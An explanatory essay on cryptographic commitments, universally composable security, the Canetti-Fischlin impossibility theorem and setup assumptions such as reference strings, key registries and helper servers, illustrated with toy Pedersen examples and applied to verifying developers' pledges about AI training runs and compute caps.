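# Composable commitments, trusted setup and verifiable pledges about AI training runs

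## What does it mean to commit to something about a training run?

A training run is the process that turns data and computing power into an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model (its weights) until its outputs improve. Outsiders see little of this beyond a large building and its electricity use, but governments, rival companies and the public have reasons to care how large a run is, what went into it and whether it happens at all. Proposals for governing AI therefore often rely on pledges, which are promises that developers, or the states that host them, make about training.

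A developer can make several kinds of pledge about its training runs. In a disclosure pledge, for example, it promises to reveal which data and code went into a particular run, how much computing the run used, and which model came out. In a cap pledge, it promises to keep every run below 10^26 arithmetic operations. In a pause pledge, it promises to train nothing new for six months.

Each pledge needs a sealed record, a statement that the developer fixes on a certain date and cannot later change unnoticed. It also needs evidence that the record is true, since a developer can seal a false log as easily as a correct one. And the developer needs a reason to keep its word once breaking it becomes profitable, such as a penalty, a contract, or a rival who would respond in kind. The balance between these needs varies a good deal. For the disclosure pledge, most of the difficulty is in providing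 the evidence. The pause pledge offers almost nothing to seal at the outset, because it concerns future months, and it requires evidence that something did not happen.

In cryptography, a commitment is a sealed value that its maker can open later but cannot change. The term is easy to misread because in ordinary speech, and in most policy documents, it means a promise. A developer can publish a cryptographic commitment to its training log without promising anything about its next run, or pledge to pause without sealing any record.

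### Sealing one value

*Universally Composable Commitments* (Canetti and Fischlin, 2001) starts from the usual picture of a commitment as a sealed envelope. In the commit phase, a committer seals a value m and gives the receiver the result, a string C. In the open phase, which may come minutes or years later, the committer reveals m along with some extra data, and the receiver checks that they match C. Hiding means that the receiver learns nothing about m before the opening. Binding means that the committer can open C to only one value. A developer sealing a training log wants hiding because the log contains trade secrets, while everyone else wants binding so that the developer can't substitute a different log later.

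The cheapest commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length (256 bits in the common standard SHA-256). Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that give the same SHA-256 output. Suppose a developer wants to seal the number of operations in a run. It draws a long random string r, called a salt, joins it to the figure m, and publishes the hash of the two together:

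C = H(r, m)

To open the commitment, the developer publishes the salt r and the committed value m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The commitment is binding because opening it to a different value would require a collision, meaning a second input with the same hash. The salt helps keep m hidden until the opening. Without it, a rival who saw the hash could try all 2,700 three-significant-digit figures between 10^24 and 10^27 on a laptop in well under a second. With a random 256-bit salt, the rival would have to guess the salt too. Hiding also requires the assumption that the hash function's outputs look random to anyone who lacks the salt, because a function can resist collisions and still leak part of its input.

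A second scheme rests on algebra. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, proposed a commitment that, in the notation now common, has the form

C = g^m h^r mod p

Here p is a large prime, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. The numbers g and h are public members of a group of q numbers, where q is also a large prime and multiplying any two members mod p gives another member. The committer picks r at random and opens the commitment by revealing m and r.

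As a toy example, let p = 23, g = 4 and h = 9. The successive powers of g mod 23 are 4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, 9, 13, 6 and 1, which form a group of order q = 11. A developer wants to commit to the size of a run that used 5 × 10^25 operations, so in units of 10^25 operations, m = 5. It draws r = 3. Mod 23, g^5 = 12 and h^3 = 16. Their product is 192, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, so the developer publishes C = 8.

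Pedersen's scheme is unconditionally hiding, which means that a receiver can infer nothing about m from the 8, however powerful its computers. Every possible m from 0 to 10 has exactly one r that would produce 8. For example, m = 0 goes with r = 5, m = 1 with r = 9, and m = 10 with r = 1. Since the developer drew r at random, all eleven values of m remain as likely as they were before the receiver saw the 8.

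Binding is another matter, and the same arithmetic shows why. The pair m = 2, r = 2 also gives 8, because g^2 = 16, h^2 = 12 and the product is again 192. A developer that found this pair could open the envelope and report 2 × 10^25 operations when it had sealed 5 × 10^25. What should stop it is the difficulty of finding the pair. Pedersen proved that anyone holding two different openings of one commitment can compute the discrete logarithm of h, which is the exponent x for which g^x = h:

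x = (m − m′) / (r′ − r) mod q

With the numbers above, (5 − 2) / (2 − 3) = −3, which is 8 mod 11, and 4^8 = 9. So cheating is at least as hard as finding x. In the toy group, x can be read off the list of powers. In a group of about 2^256 members, nobody could write out the list, and the best general methods need around 2^128 steps. Some faster methods work in groups of whole numbers mod p, like the toy one, so p has to be thousands of bits long.

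Nobody may know x in advance, because a developer that chose x = 8 itself and then announced h = 4^8 could open any of its commitments to a different value. Pedersen's remedy is to have a trusted centre choose g and h, or have the participants choose them jointly through a coin-flipping protocol.

No scheme can make both properties unconditional. If C is compatible with every value, other openings exist, and a committer with unlimited computing power could find them. Designers must choose which property depends on a computational assumption, and such assumptions can weaken. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to newer cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased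 AI models. The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) takes the NSA's list of algorithms to check as evidence that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Programmers often implement Pedersen commitments on these compact curves. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) also concludes that some curves are no longer strong enough, while others remain sound. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger curve and key sizes in the new advisory, so the agency could have recommended them without a new attack. If Valsorda is right, a developer with access to the attack could open a Pedersen commitment on such a curve to a different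 figure from the one originally committed. Unopened commitments would still hide their contents, and salted hashes would still be binding because they do not depend on discrete logarithms.

Apart from that doubt about particular groups, both schemes work when one committer seals a value for one receiver and no other protocol is running. Canetti and Fischlin's 2001 impossibility theorem is consistent with this, because it covers commitments that must stay secure while arbitrary other protocols run beside them, between two parties who share no trusted setup. Canetti and Fischlin grant that the basic definitions of hiding and binding are enough for some applications.

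### Sealing a whole log, and proving things about it

The log of a training run may hold a million entries, including batches of data, settings and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). A developer can commit to all of them with one short hash, called a Merkle root. The developer salts and hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash is left. Changing any entry would change the root. To open one entry in a log of about a million (2^20), the developer reveals the entry, its salt and 20 other hashes, one for each level of the tree. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. An inspector can then recompute the path up to the root without seeing the other entries. A correct root doesn't show that the log is complete, because an entry the developer left out of the log has no effect on the root.

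A developer may prefer not to open its commitment at all. It could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, to show that a sealed figure is below 10^26 without giving the figure. Pedersen's paper contains a simple, related technique. Suppose the developer sealed the same m = 5 a second time, for a foreign regulator, with r = 1, so that the second commitment is 12 × 9 = 108, which is 16 mod 23. The developer now announces only the difference between its two random numbers, 3 − 1 = 2. Anyone can check that 16 × h^2 gives 8 mod 23, the first commitment, and conclude that the two regulators hold commitments to the same figure, without learning what it is. However, the proof covers only the committed numbers, so a developer that sealed the same false figure twice would pass.

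Attestation is a signed statement, made by the chip doing the work, about what code it is running. The manufacturer places a secret signing key in the chip. When a verifier sends a fresh random challenge, the chip hashes the code it has loaded and signs that hash together with the challenge. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. The challenge prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The signature is only as reliable as the chip's resistance to tampering, which the verifier usually has to take on trust, so engineers call such a device trusted hardware.

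### Counting operations and checking claims

The cap pledge limits training compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP per second is a different quantity that measures a chip's speed. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days.

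California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exceeding that figure is legal but triggers duties. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count covers both integer and floating-point operations, and that it includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. A model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and another 5 × 10^25 to refine exceeds the threshold, though neither stage does alone. A pledge to cap compute that uses this definition therefore needs a record of which runs built on which.

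Someone has to check such a record. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification broadly as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. In AI governance, those actions include the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and the amount of computing it used. The brief adds that checking should not expose proprietary information or weaken the system's security. The developer trains models and makes the claim, and the verifier, which may be a regulator, an auditor or a rival state, checks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the party that has to prove its compliance may be a private institution or, under an international agreement, a state, so a government can also be in the developer's position.

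The verifier has to establish different things for different pledges. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that evaluation results are authentic as separate goals. A pause pledge requires the first two and could be verified without evaluation results, whereas a disclosure pledge may depend heavily on them.

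Much of this work starts from compute because data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave few traces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that large-scale training needs physical chips in detectable and measurable quantities, and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* bases its whole framework on accounting for compute. If a verifier can match all large-scale use of AI compute to permitted activities, none remains for forbidden ones.

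The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes current rules in the EU, the US and China under which developers document and report on the capacities of their own systems. It warns that such self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight. American state laws take a similar approach. Those in California, New York and Illinois all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

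Part of the explanation is technical, since methods for reading a model's inner workings are still too weak to settle most claims about it. Secrecy accounts for much of the rest. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that companies fear losing their methods to competitors and states fear exposing weaknesses to other states. Developers generally give outside evaluators only "black box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not inspect its weights, algorithms or training data. Such an evaluator cannot reliably tell from the answers whether the model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train or twice as many.

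## What does the impossibility theorem say, and why is it true?

Hiding and binding provide only what cryptographers call stand-alone security, which doesn't account for anything else happening on the network. In practice, a developer may send commitments to its figures to several regulators while its rivals publish their own commitments, and a commitment that is both hiding and binding can still fail under those conditions.

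Pedersen's scheme fails because a rival can turn someone else's commitment into a related one with a single multiplication. In the toy example, a developer sealed m = 5 with r = 3 and published C = 8. A rival who sees only the 8 can multiply it by g = 4 and publish the result, 32, which is 9 mod 23. This is a valid commitment to m + 1, because multiplying g^5 h^3 by g gives g^6 h^3. The rival doesn't know m, so it can't open its commitment until the developer reveals m = 5 and r = 3. It can then announce m = 6 and r = 3, which match the commitment it published. If the figures were sealed bids for a building site, the rival would win by 1 without breaking either hiding or binding. Cryptographers call this mauling, and they call a commitment that resists it non-malleable.

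A cruder attack is to copy the commitment. Canetti and Fischlin describe a party B who receives a commitment from A and forwards it to C as B's own. When A opens it, B opens it too. Two auditors who were meant to estimate the size of a training run independently could give identical estimates because one had forwarded the other's commitment.

Another difficulty arises when the receiver chooses which of many commitments to open, as an inspector of a sealed training log would. The unopened entries should stay secret, but in 2001 nobody could prove this from the basic definitions. Canetti and Fischlin, writing that year, used this "selective decommitment" problem as their first example of what those definitions lack.

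Cryptographers had been fixing such problems one at a time. The standard definition of non-malleability, for instance, covers only interactions with other copies of the same protocol. Canetti and Fischlin point out that it is easy to devise two commitment schemes that each meet this definition, even though a receiver can turn a commitment under one into a commitment to a related value under the other.

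Quantum key distribution, which uses quantum signals to give two people a shared secret key, shows how long such a gap can go unnoticed. According to *Categorical Composable Cryptography* (Broadbent and Karvonen, 2022), researchers proposed the method in the 1980s and published the first proofs of security against attackers with unlimited computing power a decade later. They then realised that the definition behind the proofs did not guarantee that the key was safe to use, because leaking part of it could compromise the rest. They eventually developed a stronger definition and new proofs.

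### Real world, ideal world

Canetti's framework for universally composable (UC) security defines security by comparing a protocol with an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party that performs the task perfectly, rather than by listing known attacks. The protocol is secure if running it is as good as using that trusted party, whatever else is happening at the same time.

In the real world, the parties run the protocol. An adversary reads every message, decides when to deliver it, and takes control of some of the parties. A program called the environment runs alongside them and represents everything else on the network, including all the other protocols. The environment chooses the parties' inputs, reads their outputs and can exchange information with the adversary at any time. At the end it outputs a bit, 0 or 1.

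In the ideal world, the honest parties send their inputs to the ideal functionality instead of running a protocol, and they pass on whatever it returns. A simulator replaces the adversary. It controls the corrupted parties' interaction with the functionality, and it must give the environment a convincing imitation of the attack the adversary would have carried out.

The protocol securely realises the functionality if, for every adversary, there is a simulator such that, for every environment, the difference

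|Pr[environment outputs 1 in the real world] − Pr[environment outputs 1 in the ideal world]|

is negligible. That means it shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every fixed c as the security parameter k, roughly the length of the keys, increases. Anything an attacker can achieve against such a protocol, a simulator could also have achieved against the trusted party, and a well-chosen trusted party gives attackers very little to work with.

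The simulator may not rewind the environment. In older security proofs, the simulator could run the attacker as a program, save its state, send it a question, then return to the saved state and send a different question. Two answers from the same starting point often reveal a secret that one answer does not. A UC simulator gets only one live conversation with the environment. This restriction makes sense because the environment represents the rest of the internet, which nobody can return to an earlier moment.

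Meeting these demands lets a designer use Canetti's composition theorem. The designer can prove a large protocol secure assuming it uses the trusted party, and then replace the trusted party with any protocol that realises it. The large protocol remains secure after the replacement, even with an unlimited number of copies running beside arbitrary other protocols.

### The ideal envelope

Canetti and Fischlin's ideal functionality for commitment, F_com, handles a single bit b. It follows two instructions, in which P_i is the committer, P_j is the receiver and sid is a label for the session:

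1. On receiving (Commit, sid, P_i, P_j, b) from P_i, record b and send (Receipt, sid, P_i, P_j) to P_j and the simulator. Ignore any later Commit message.
2. On receiving (Open, sid, P_i, P_j) from P_i, send (Open, sid, P_i, P_j, b) to P_j and the simulator if a bit b is on record, and then halt. If there is none, just halt.

Hiding is perfect because the receipt does not contain b, and binding is perfect because nobody can alter the record. Mauling is impossible because a rival would have to give F_com an actual value, and the rival in the bidding example did not know which number it was sealing.

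A protocol that realises F_com must have a simulator that can both extract and equivocate. When the committer is corrupt, the simulator must extract the committed bit from the commitment messages, because it has to submit that bit to F_com straight away. When the committer is honest and the receiver is corrupt, the simulator has only a receipt, so it must equivocate by producing a convincing commitment that it can later open to whichever bit F_com reveals.

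Pedersen's scheme allows equivocation by anyone who knows the discrete logarithm x, as the two openings of the 8 showed. But nobody can extract the committed value from the published number, because the scheme is unconditionally hiding. A salted hash in the plain model allows neither in practice, because a simulator that sees only the hash would have to guess a 256-bit salt to extract the value and find a collision to equivocate. These examples don't rule out a more sophisticated protocol, perhaps with many rounds of messages, that allows both.

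### The theorem and its proof

Canetti and Fischlin proved that no bilateral, terminating protocol securely realises F_com in the plain model, where the parties have authenticated channels and nothing else that they jointly trust. A protocol is bilateral if every party except the committer and the receiver stays idle. It is terminating if, when both are honest, the receiver has a non-negligible probability of accepting the commitment and issuing a receipt, and likewise of accepting a valid opening. The theorem holds even if each environment may have its own simulator, which is a weaker requirement than the usual one of a single simulator for all environments.

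The termination condition excludes an empty solution. Adversaries and simulators in this model may delay messages forever, so a protocol that sends nothing and outputs nothing looks exactly like an ideal world in which the simulator never delivers anything. Such a protocol securely realises every functionality but is useless, as Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell (2005) observe in *On the Limitations of Universally Composable Two-Party Computation Without Set-Up Assumptions*.

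The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some two-party protocol realises F_com. It considers a corrupted committer and an honest receiver. The corrupted committer only forwards the environment's messages to the receiver and reports the replies. The environment picks a random bit b and runs the honest committer's program itself, so the receiver sees an ordinary commitment to b. After the receiver issues a receipt, the environment opens the commitment, again by following the honest program. It outputs 1 if the receiver ends up with b, and 0 otherwise.

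In the real world, the receiver always ends a completed run with b. In the ideal world, the receiver gets the bit that the simulator submitted to F_com before the opening began. If the simulator often submitted the wrong bit, the environment would often output 0 and could tell the two worlds apart. Since the protocol is assumed to be secure, the simulator must submit the right bit almost every time. It must do this using only the messages of the commit phase, without rewinding the program that sent them.

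Now suppose the committer is honest and the receiver is corrupt. The environment gives the committer a random bit b to commit to. The receiver runs a copy of the simulator from the previous scenario, relaying messages between it and the committer until the copy outputs the bit it would submit to F_com. The honest committer runs exactly the program that the environment ran before, so the copy's interaction is the same as in that scenario. It therefore outputs b almost every time, which lets the receiver learn b before the commitment is opened.

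When F_com replaces the protocol, a cheating receiver gets a receipt that does not depend on b, so whatever it does with the receipt, it guesses b correctly with probability exactly one half. An environment that outputs 1 whenever the guess is right outputs 1 almost always in the real world and half the time in the ideal world. The environment therefore distinguishes the two worlds, so the protocol is not secure.

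The argument also covers protocols that often fail to finish, because Canetti and Fischlin have the cheating receiver guess at random whenever the simulator stops without outputting a bit. If the simulator output a bit in only one run in ten but was always correct when it did, the receiver would be correct in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent of runs, which is still detectably above 50 per cent.

The contradiction arises because the simulator has no advantage over a real participant. Canetti and colleagues note that in other models a simulator can rewind the other side or inspect its code, which a cheat in a live conversation cannot do. In the plain UC model the simulator has neither power, so a cheat can do to an honest party anything the simulator can do to a cheat. Setup assumptions, such as a public string that the simulator may choose, avoid the theorem by giving the simulator back an advantage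 over real participants.

### How far the result reaches

The proof of the theorem uses no unproven hardness assumption. Canetti and colleagues, who extended it to many other tasks, stress that their results hold unconditionally, even though they rule out protocols that aim only at security against attackers with limited computing power. A better hash function or a proof that factoring is hard would therefore not help. Stronger signatures would not help either, since the theorem holds even when the parties have channels on which nobody can alter a message or forge its sender. It also holds when the attacker must choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts, and the proofs do not depend on the attacker breaking off once it has learned what it wanted.

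Canetti's *Treading the Impossible* lists commitment as one of four basic tasks, along with coin tossing, zero-knowledge proofs and oblivious transfer. In coin tossing, two parties who distrust each other produce a random bit that neither controls. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers two values and the receiver chooses one to learn, without the sender finding out which. A protocol with ideal access to any of the four can realise the other three and practically every other task, but two parties in the plain model can realise none of them.

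Canetti and colleagues asked the same question about computing a function of two private inputs. They proved that a deterministic function cannot be computed securely unless it is "completely revealing", meaning that each party could choose an input for which the output fully reveals the other's input. Two developers who want to learn only whose training run was larger cannot do so securely, because both would receive the same answer and it depends on both inputs, which is enough to make the task impossible. Key exchange, secure messaging, digital signatures and public-key encryption remain possible. In key exchange and secure messaging, the two parties are guarding against an outsider, not each other.

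Prabhakaran and Rosulek, in *Cryptographic Complexity of Multi-party Computation Problems*, found the exact boundary for two-party tasks. Take two separate copies of an ideal functionality. Alice uses the left copy and Bob uses the right one. Between them sits a go-between program, which plays Bob's part in the left copy and Alice's part in the right one. The functionality is splittable if some go-between can make the pair behave so much like a single copy that no environment notices the difference. Prabhakaran and Rosulek proved that a two-party functionality has a secure protocol over private channels if and only if it is splittable. (This simple version of the theorem covers functionalities that do not deal directly with the adversary and do not change their behaviour when a party is corrupt.)

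Checking whether a task is splittable usually takes a few lines, because the test involves only ideal functionalities and no protocol.

| Task | What the go-between gets from the left copy | What it must supply to the right copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | The message | The message | Splittable |
| Commitment | A receipt | The sealed bit | Wrong bit half the time |
| Coin tossing | A random bit | Nothing | Alice's and Bob's coins differ half the time |
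| Zero-knowledge proof | Word that the statement is true | The secret that proves it | Fails when the secret is hard to find |
| Oblivious transfer | One of the two values | Both values | Has to guess the missing one |

The characterisation applies both to parties with unlimited computing power and to those limited to feasible computations. Zero knowledge is the exception in the table, because a go-between with unlimited power could search for the secret. Rosulek later used a stronger form of unsplittability in *Universal Composability from Essentially Any Trusted Setup* to study which kinds of setup help.

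### The same result drawn with wires

Broadbent and Karvonen proved the two-party result without specifying what kind of computer the parties use. They represent each process as a box with wires for inputs and outputs. They connect boxes in sequence or place them side by side, following the rules of a symmetric monoidal category. The two-party theorem also requires that wires can bend, so that an output can become an input, and that pulling a bent wire straight leaves an ordinary wire. A category that meets this requirement is called compact closed. A bent wire with one end at Alice and the other at Bob represents a two-way channel between them.

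Let r be the resource that Alice and Bob want to build, such as an ideal commitment. Let f_A and f_B be their halves of the protocol, and let a dot stand for joining two boxes by a wire. If both follow the protocol, they must get the resource:

f_A · f_B = r

Suppose that Bob cheats in the simplest possible way, by running nothing and exposing his end of the channel. What remains is Alice's half with a loose wire. Security against Bob requires the ideal resource, with some simulator s_B attached on Bob's side, to behave in the same way. Security against Alice gives a matching equation with a simulator s_A:

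f_A = r · s_B

f_B = s_A · r

Putting these into the equation for the honest protocol gives

r = f_A · f_B = r · s_B · s_A · r = r · g · r

where g is the two simulators joined together. Any resource that two parties can build securely from a channel must therefore equal two copies of itself connected by some process g. That process is Prabhakaran and Rosulek's go-between, and the derivation shows where it comes from.

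Commitment violates the equation. Suppose a tester commits to a random bit at Alice's end. With one copy of r, Bob gets a receipt, and when the tester opens the commitment, he gets the same bit. With two copies, Bob's receipt comes from the second copy, so g must commit to a bit there when all it has received from the first copy is a receipt. When the tester opens the commitment, Bob's bit therefore matches with probability at most one half. This derivation assumes perfect security, but allowing approximate security does not make the protocol possible. If the protocol's error shrank towards zero as the keys grew, the two sides of the equation would become ever harder to tell apart, but for commitment the difference stays at one half or more.

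Nothing in the derivation depends on bits, running times or the design of a computer. Broadbent and Karvonen cite several theoretical models of interactive computation that are compact closed, including probabilistic and quantum ones, and in all of these composable commitment is impossible without setup. Giving Alice and Bob quantum computers and a quantum channel therefore does not help them. (A similar diagram for three parties rules out building secure broadcast from private channels.)

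This generality depends on having a suitable model. Broadbent and Karvonen acknowledge that a realistic model for cryptography should allow for random choices, messages that arrive at unpredictable times and a changing number of parties, and that building one is not trivial. They analyse key exchange in a concrete model that uses fixed, synchronised rounds and does not naturally accommodate a two-stage task like commitment. This matters little for ordinary computers, because Canetti and Fischlin's proof already covers them. For quantum protocols, how far the theorem applies to a real system depends on how well a compact closed model describes that system.

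### Is the definition too strict?

An engineer could object that the theorem is about the UC definition and doesn't make commitments any less useful. The proof gives an attacker no way to read or alter a salted hash. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible setting, and the reason the guarantee fails, that a hypothetical simulator cannot extract the committed value, looks like a technicality.

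However, requiring that a simulator can extract the value matters in practice, because it is a formal way of requiring that committers know what they have sealed. The rival who turned an 8 into a 9 had sealed a number without knowing what it was. A designer who drops the requirement has to rule out such attacks with narrower properties and hope that the list of properties is complete.

Lindell (2003), in *General Composition and Universal Composability in Secure Multiparty Computation*, tested the objection by starting from the goal instead of the definition. The goal was a protocol that stays secure when it runs at the same time as arbitrary other protocols, with security still measured by comparison with a trusted party. Lindell proved that meeting this goal is equivalent to satisfying a variant of UC security in which each environment may have its own simulator. Canetti and Fischlin's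 theorem already covers that variant, so the impossibility applies to anyone who wants this kind of security, whether or not they use Canetti's framework. Lindell concludes that the UC definition is not overly restrictive.

A weaker goal is a protocol that stays secure when only copies of itself are running alongside it. Lindell's *Lower Bounds and Impossibility Results for Concurrent Self Composition* proves that even this is impossible for large classes of tasks. If the number of copies is fixed in advance, a protocol for a large class of tasks must still exchange at least m bits to stay secure in m simultaneous runs, so one that exchanges 10,000 bits cannot be secure in more than 10,000 runs at once.

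Canetti reaches a similar conclusion about looser definitions: any that two parties can satisfy in the plain model either give up general composability or are too weak to ensure even stand-alone security in the usual sense. But Canetti accepts that some relaxations are meaningful. One gives the simulator far more computing power than any real attacker has. The proof then fails at the step where the cheating receiver runs the simulator, because no real receiver has enough computing power to do so. Rosulek counts this among the relaxations that permit secure protocols for all tasks and keep useful composition properties. Its guarantee is weaker, since a feasible attack on the protocol may correspond only to an ideal-world attack that needs an infeasible amount of computation. This matters little for an ideal commitment, because no amount of computation will get a bit out of a receipt that doesn't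 contain it. It matters more when the commitment runs beside a protocol that relies on a hard problem, because a simulator with that much power could solve the problem too.

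## Which setup assumptions make composable commitments possible?

A setup assumption stops the cheating receiver in the impossibility proof by giving the simulator something that no real participant has. If the simulator needs a secret that the receiver can't obtain in order to extract or equivocate, running the simulator's program no longer helps the receiver.

In Pedersen's scheme, a committer who knows the exponent relating h to g can open a commitment to any value. In the toy example h = g^8 mod 23, so the commitment g^m h^r equals g^(m + 8r), and only the remainder of m + 8r after division by 11 matters. The developer sealed m = 5 with r = 3, which gives 29, or 7 mod 11. Someone who knows the exponent 8 can open the same commitment as m = 1 by using r = 9, because 1 + 8r is then also 7 mod 11. Cryptographers call this exponent a trapdoor. It lets a committer cheat, but it also lets a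 simulator equivocate, as a proof of composable security requires.

### A public string with a hidden trapdoor

A common reference string (CRS) is a public string that someone draws honestly from a known distribution before the protocol begins. It could include Pedersen's g and h. Nobody has the trapdoor for the string that the real participants get. In the ideal world no real protocol runs, so the simulator generates its own string for its imitation and keeps the trapdoor.

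The simulator must also extract, so Canetti and Fischlin's own protocol adds a public encryption key to the string. Canetti sketches this protocol, which seals a single bit, in *Treading the Impossible*. The protocol also uses a pair of functions for which nobody without a trapdoor can find inputs that give the same output. Pedersen's formula supplies a simple example, in which sealing 0 gives h^r and sealing 1 gives g h^r. In the toy group, r = 10 for the bit 0 and r = 3 for the bit 1 both give 18, but in a large group only someone with the trapdoor could find such a pair.

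To commit to 1, the committer publishes 18 and two ciphertexts. The first ciphertext contains a dummy 0 and the second contains r = 3. (For the bit 0, their positions would be swapped.) To open the commitment, the committer reveals the bit, r, and the random numbers it used to encrypt r, but doesn't open the ciphertext with the dummy.

A simulator that made the string can extract the bit by decrypting both ciphertexts and checking which one contains a working r. To equivocate, it publishes 18, encrypts 10 in the first ciphertext and 3 in the second, then opens whichever ciphertext matches the bit that F_com reveals. Each ciphertext also contains a label naming the committer, the receiver and the session, so a rival cannot reuse the ciphertext.

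Whoever draws the string could keep the trapdoors and have the simulator's powers in the real world. Canetti warns that nobody would detect this. Kidron and Lindell (2011), in *Impossibility Results for Universal Composability in Public-Key Models and with Fixed Inputs*, add that they may be able to learn every party's inputs in every run just by eavesdropping.

A multi-party ceremony spreads the trust over many people. In the toy group, a first participant could pick the secret 3 and publish 4^3 mod 23 = 18, and a second could pick 10 and publish 18^10 mod 23 = 9, which gives h = 9 again. The trapdoor is the exponent, 3 × 10 = 30, or 8 mod 11, and in a large group neither participant could work it out alone. It stays out of reach if at least one participant deletes its secret, although nobody can check afterwards that anyone did. Two rivals in the plain model cannot rely on a ceremony held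 only between themselves, because that would give them a composable commitment without setup, which is impossible. They need a further assumption, such as a third participant whom both trust.

A public randomness beacon takes the string from something nobody controls. Canetti mentions astronomical measurements, stock market fluctuations and network delays. These are hard to predict, but nobody knows their exact distribution, and the usual security proofs fail if the distribution changes even slightly. Processing the string to make it look uniform does not solve this. If an attacker can influence the sampling process and the simulator gets only samples, commitment is impossible even when the string is almost fully random.

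Composable commitments become possible again if the simulator knows the sampling procedure and the procedure is fast, has a short description and produces enough randomness. Canetti illustrates this with a zero-knowledge proof in which the prover shows that either its statement is true or the beacon's string has a short description. Suppose no single string has a probability above 2^−1000. Fewer than 2^501 descriptions are 500 bits long or shorter, so the chance that any of them fits the real string is below 2^−499, and a cheating prover cannot rely on the second alternative. The simulator can, because it generates its own string from a short seed.

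### Registered keys

In a key registry, each party records a public key under its name and either proves that it knows the matching secret key or lets the registrar generate both. The protocol then doesn't need a single string that everyone trusts. To use a registry, Canetti and Fischlin's scheme only has to assign the encryption key to the committer and the pair of functions to the receiver. Each party then holds the secret that could be used against it, since the committer's decryption key would reveal the committed bit and the receiver's trapdoor would let a committer change it.

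The simulator plays the registry, so it holds the corrupt parties' secret keys. It can use a corrupt committer's decryption key to extract the committed value, and a corrupt receiver's trapdoor to equivocate. Several registrars can share the work. Each party must then trust its own registrar to keep its key secret, but needs to trust the others only to register well-formed keys. The proof for this version covers attackers who choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, but not those who choose during it.

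Kidron and Lindell examined which kinds of registry are enough. They started with a bulletin board that records whatever key a party submits, roughly the service that certificate authorities provide for authenticated communication.

| Registry | What it guarantees | Composable commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin board | The key on record is the one the party submitted | Impossible |
| Bare public keys | The same, and everyone registers before the protocol begins | Impossible |
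| Independent keys | Nobody can read the board until everyone has registered | Possible |
| Strong bare public keys | Everyone registers while no protocol of any kind is running | Possible |
| Active registration | The registry has the secret key behind each corrupt party's public key | Possible |

A bare registry fails because a corrupt party can register a key without knowing its secret, or copy another party's key, so the registry gives the simulator nothing useful. Kidron and Lindell regard the strong bare model as highly unrealistic. Independent keys work because the parties can combine them into a fair coin toss, which gives them a reference string.

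Kidron and Lindell reject using a certificate authority's own public key as the reference string because it demands far more trust. An authority that posts false keys must actively attack each conversation it wants to compromise, whereas whoever generates a reference string only has to listen. They also show that composable security survives if the authority follows the rules but leaks everything it knows, since it can publish a random string with no hidden secret. Security fails if the authority cheats in a way that looks honest from outside.

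### Helpers and deadlines

Composable commitments are also possible if the two parties enlist helper servers and a majority of the participants, servers included, are honest. A panel of verifiers run by different governments could provide the servers. Canetti notes that some standard protocols are composable when fewer than a third of the participants are corrupt and communication is authenticated and synchronised, and that further techniques extend this to any corrupt minority.

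The simulator has an advantage because it plays all the honest helpers and so sees their points. Suppose a developer seals the figure 5 among three helpers by choosing the line 5 + 3x mod 11 and giving each helper one point on it. Helper 1 gets 8, helper 2 gets 0 and helper 3 gets 3. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the figure, but one point alone reveals nothing about the figure. If the developer and one helper are corrupt, the simulator holds the other two helpers' points and can extract the figure from them.

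Now suppose the receiver and helper 1 are corrupt. The simulator gives helper 1 an arbitrary point, say 8, and waits. If F_com later reveals that the figure was 2, the simulator draws the line 2 + 6x, which also passes through helper 1's point, and has the honest helpers announce 3 and 9. Two corrupt helpers would have the same powers in reality. They could read the sealed figure early without leaving a trace, or help the developer change it. (A full protocol also needs checks to stop a single helper from announcing a false point.)

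Timing assumptions use a deadline instead of helpers. In the simplest version that Canetti describes, two parties each send a random string in the same round, and neither receives the other's string until it is too late to change its own. They combine the strings bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. They use the result as a reference string. The simulator can ignore the deadline and read the corrupt party's string before choosing the honest party's. It can therefore make the result a string whose trapdoor it knows.

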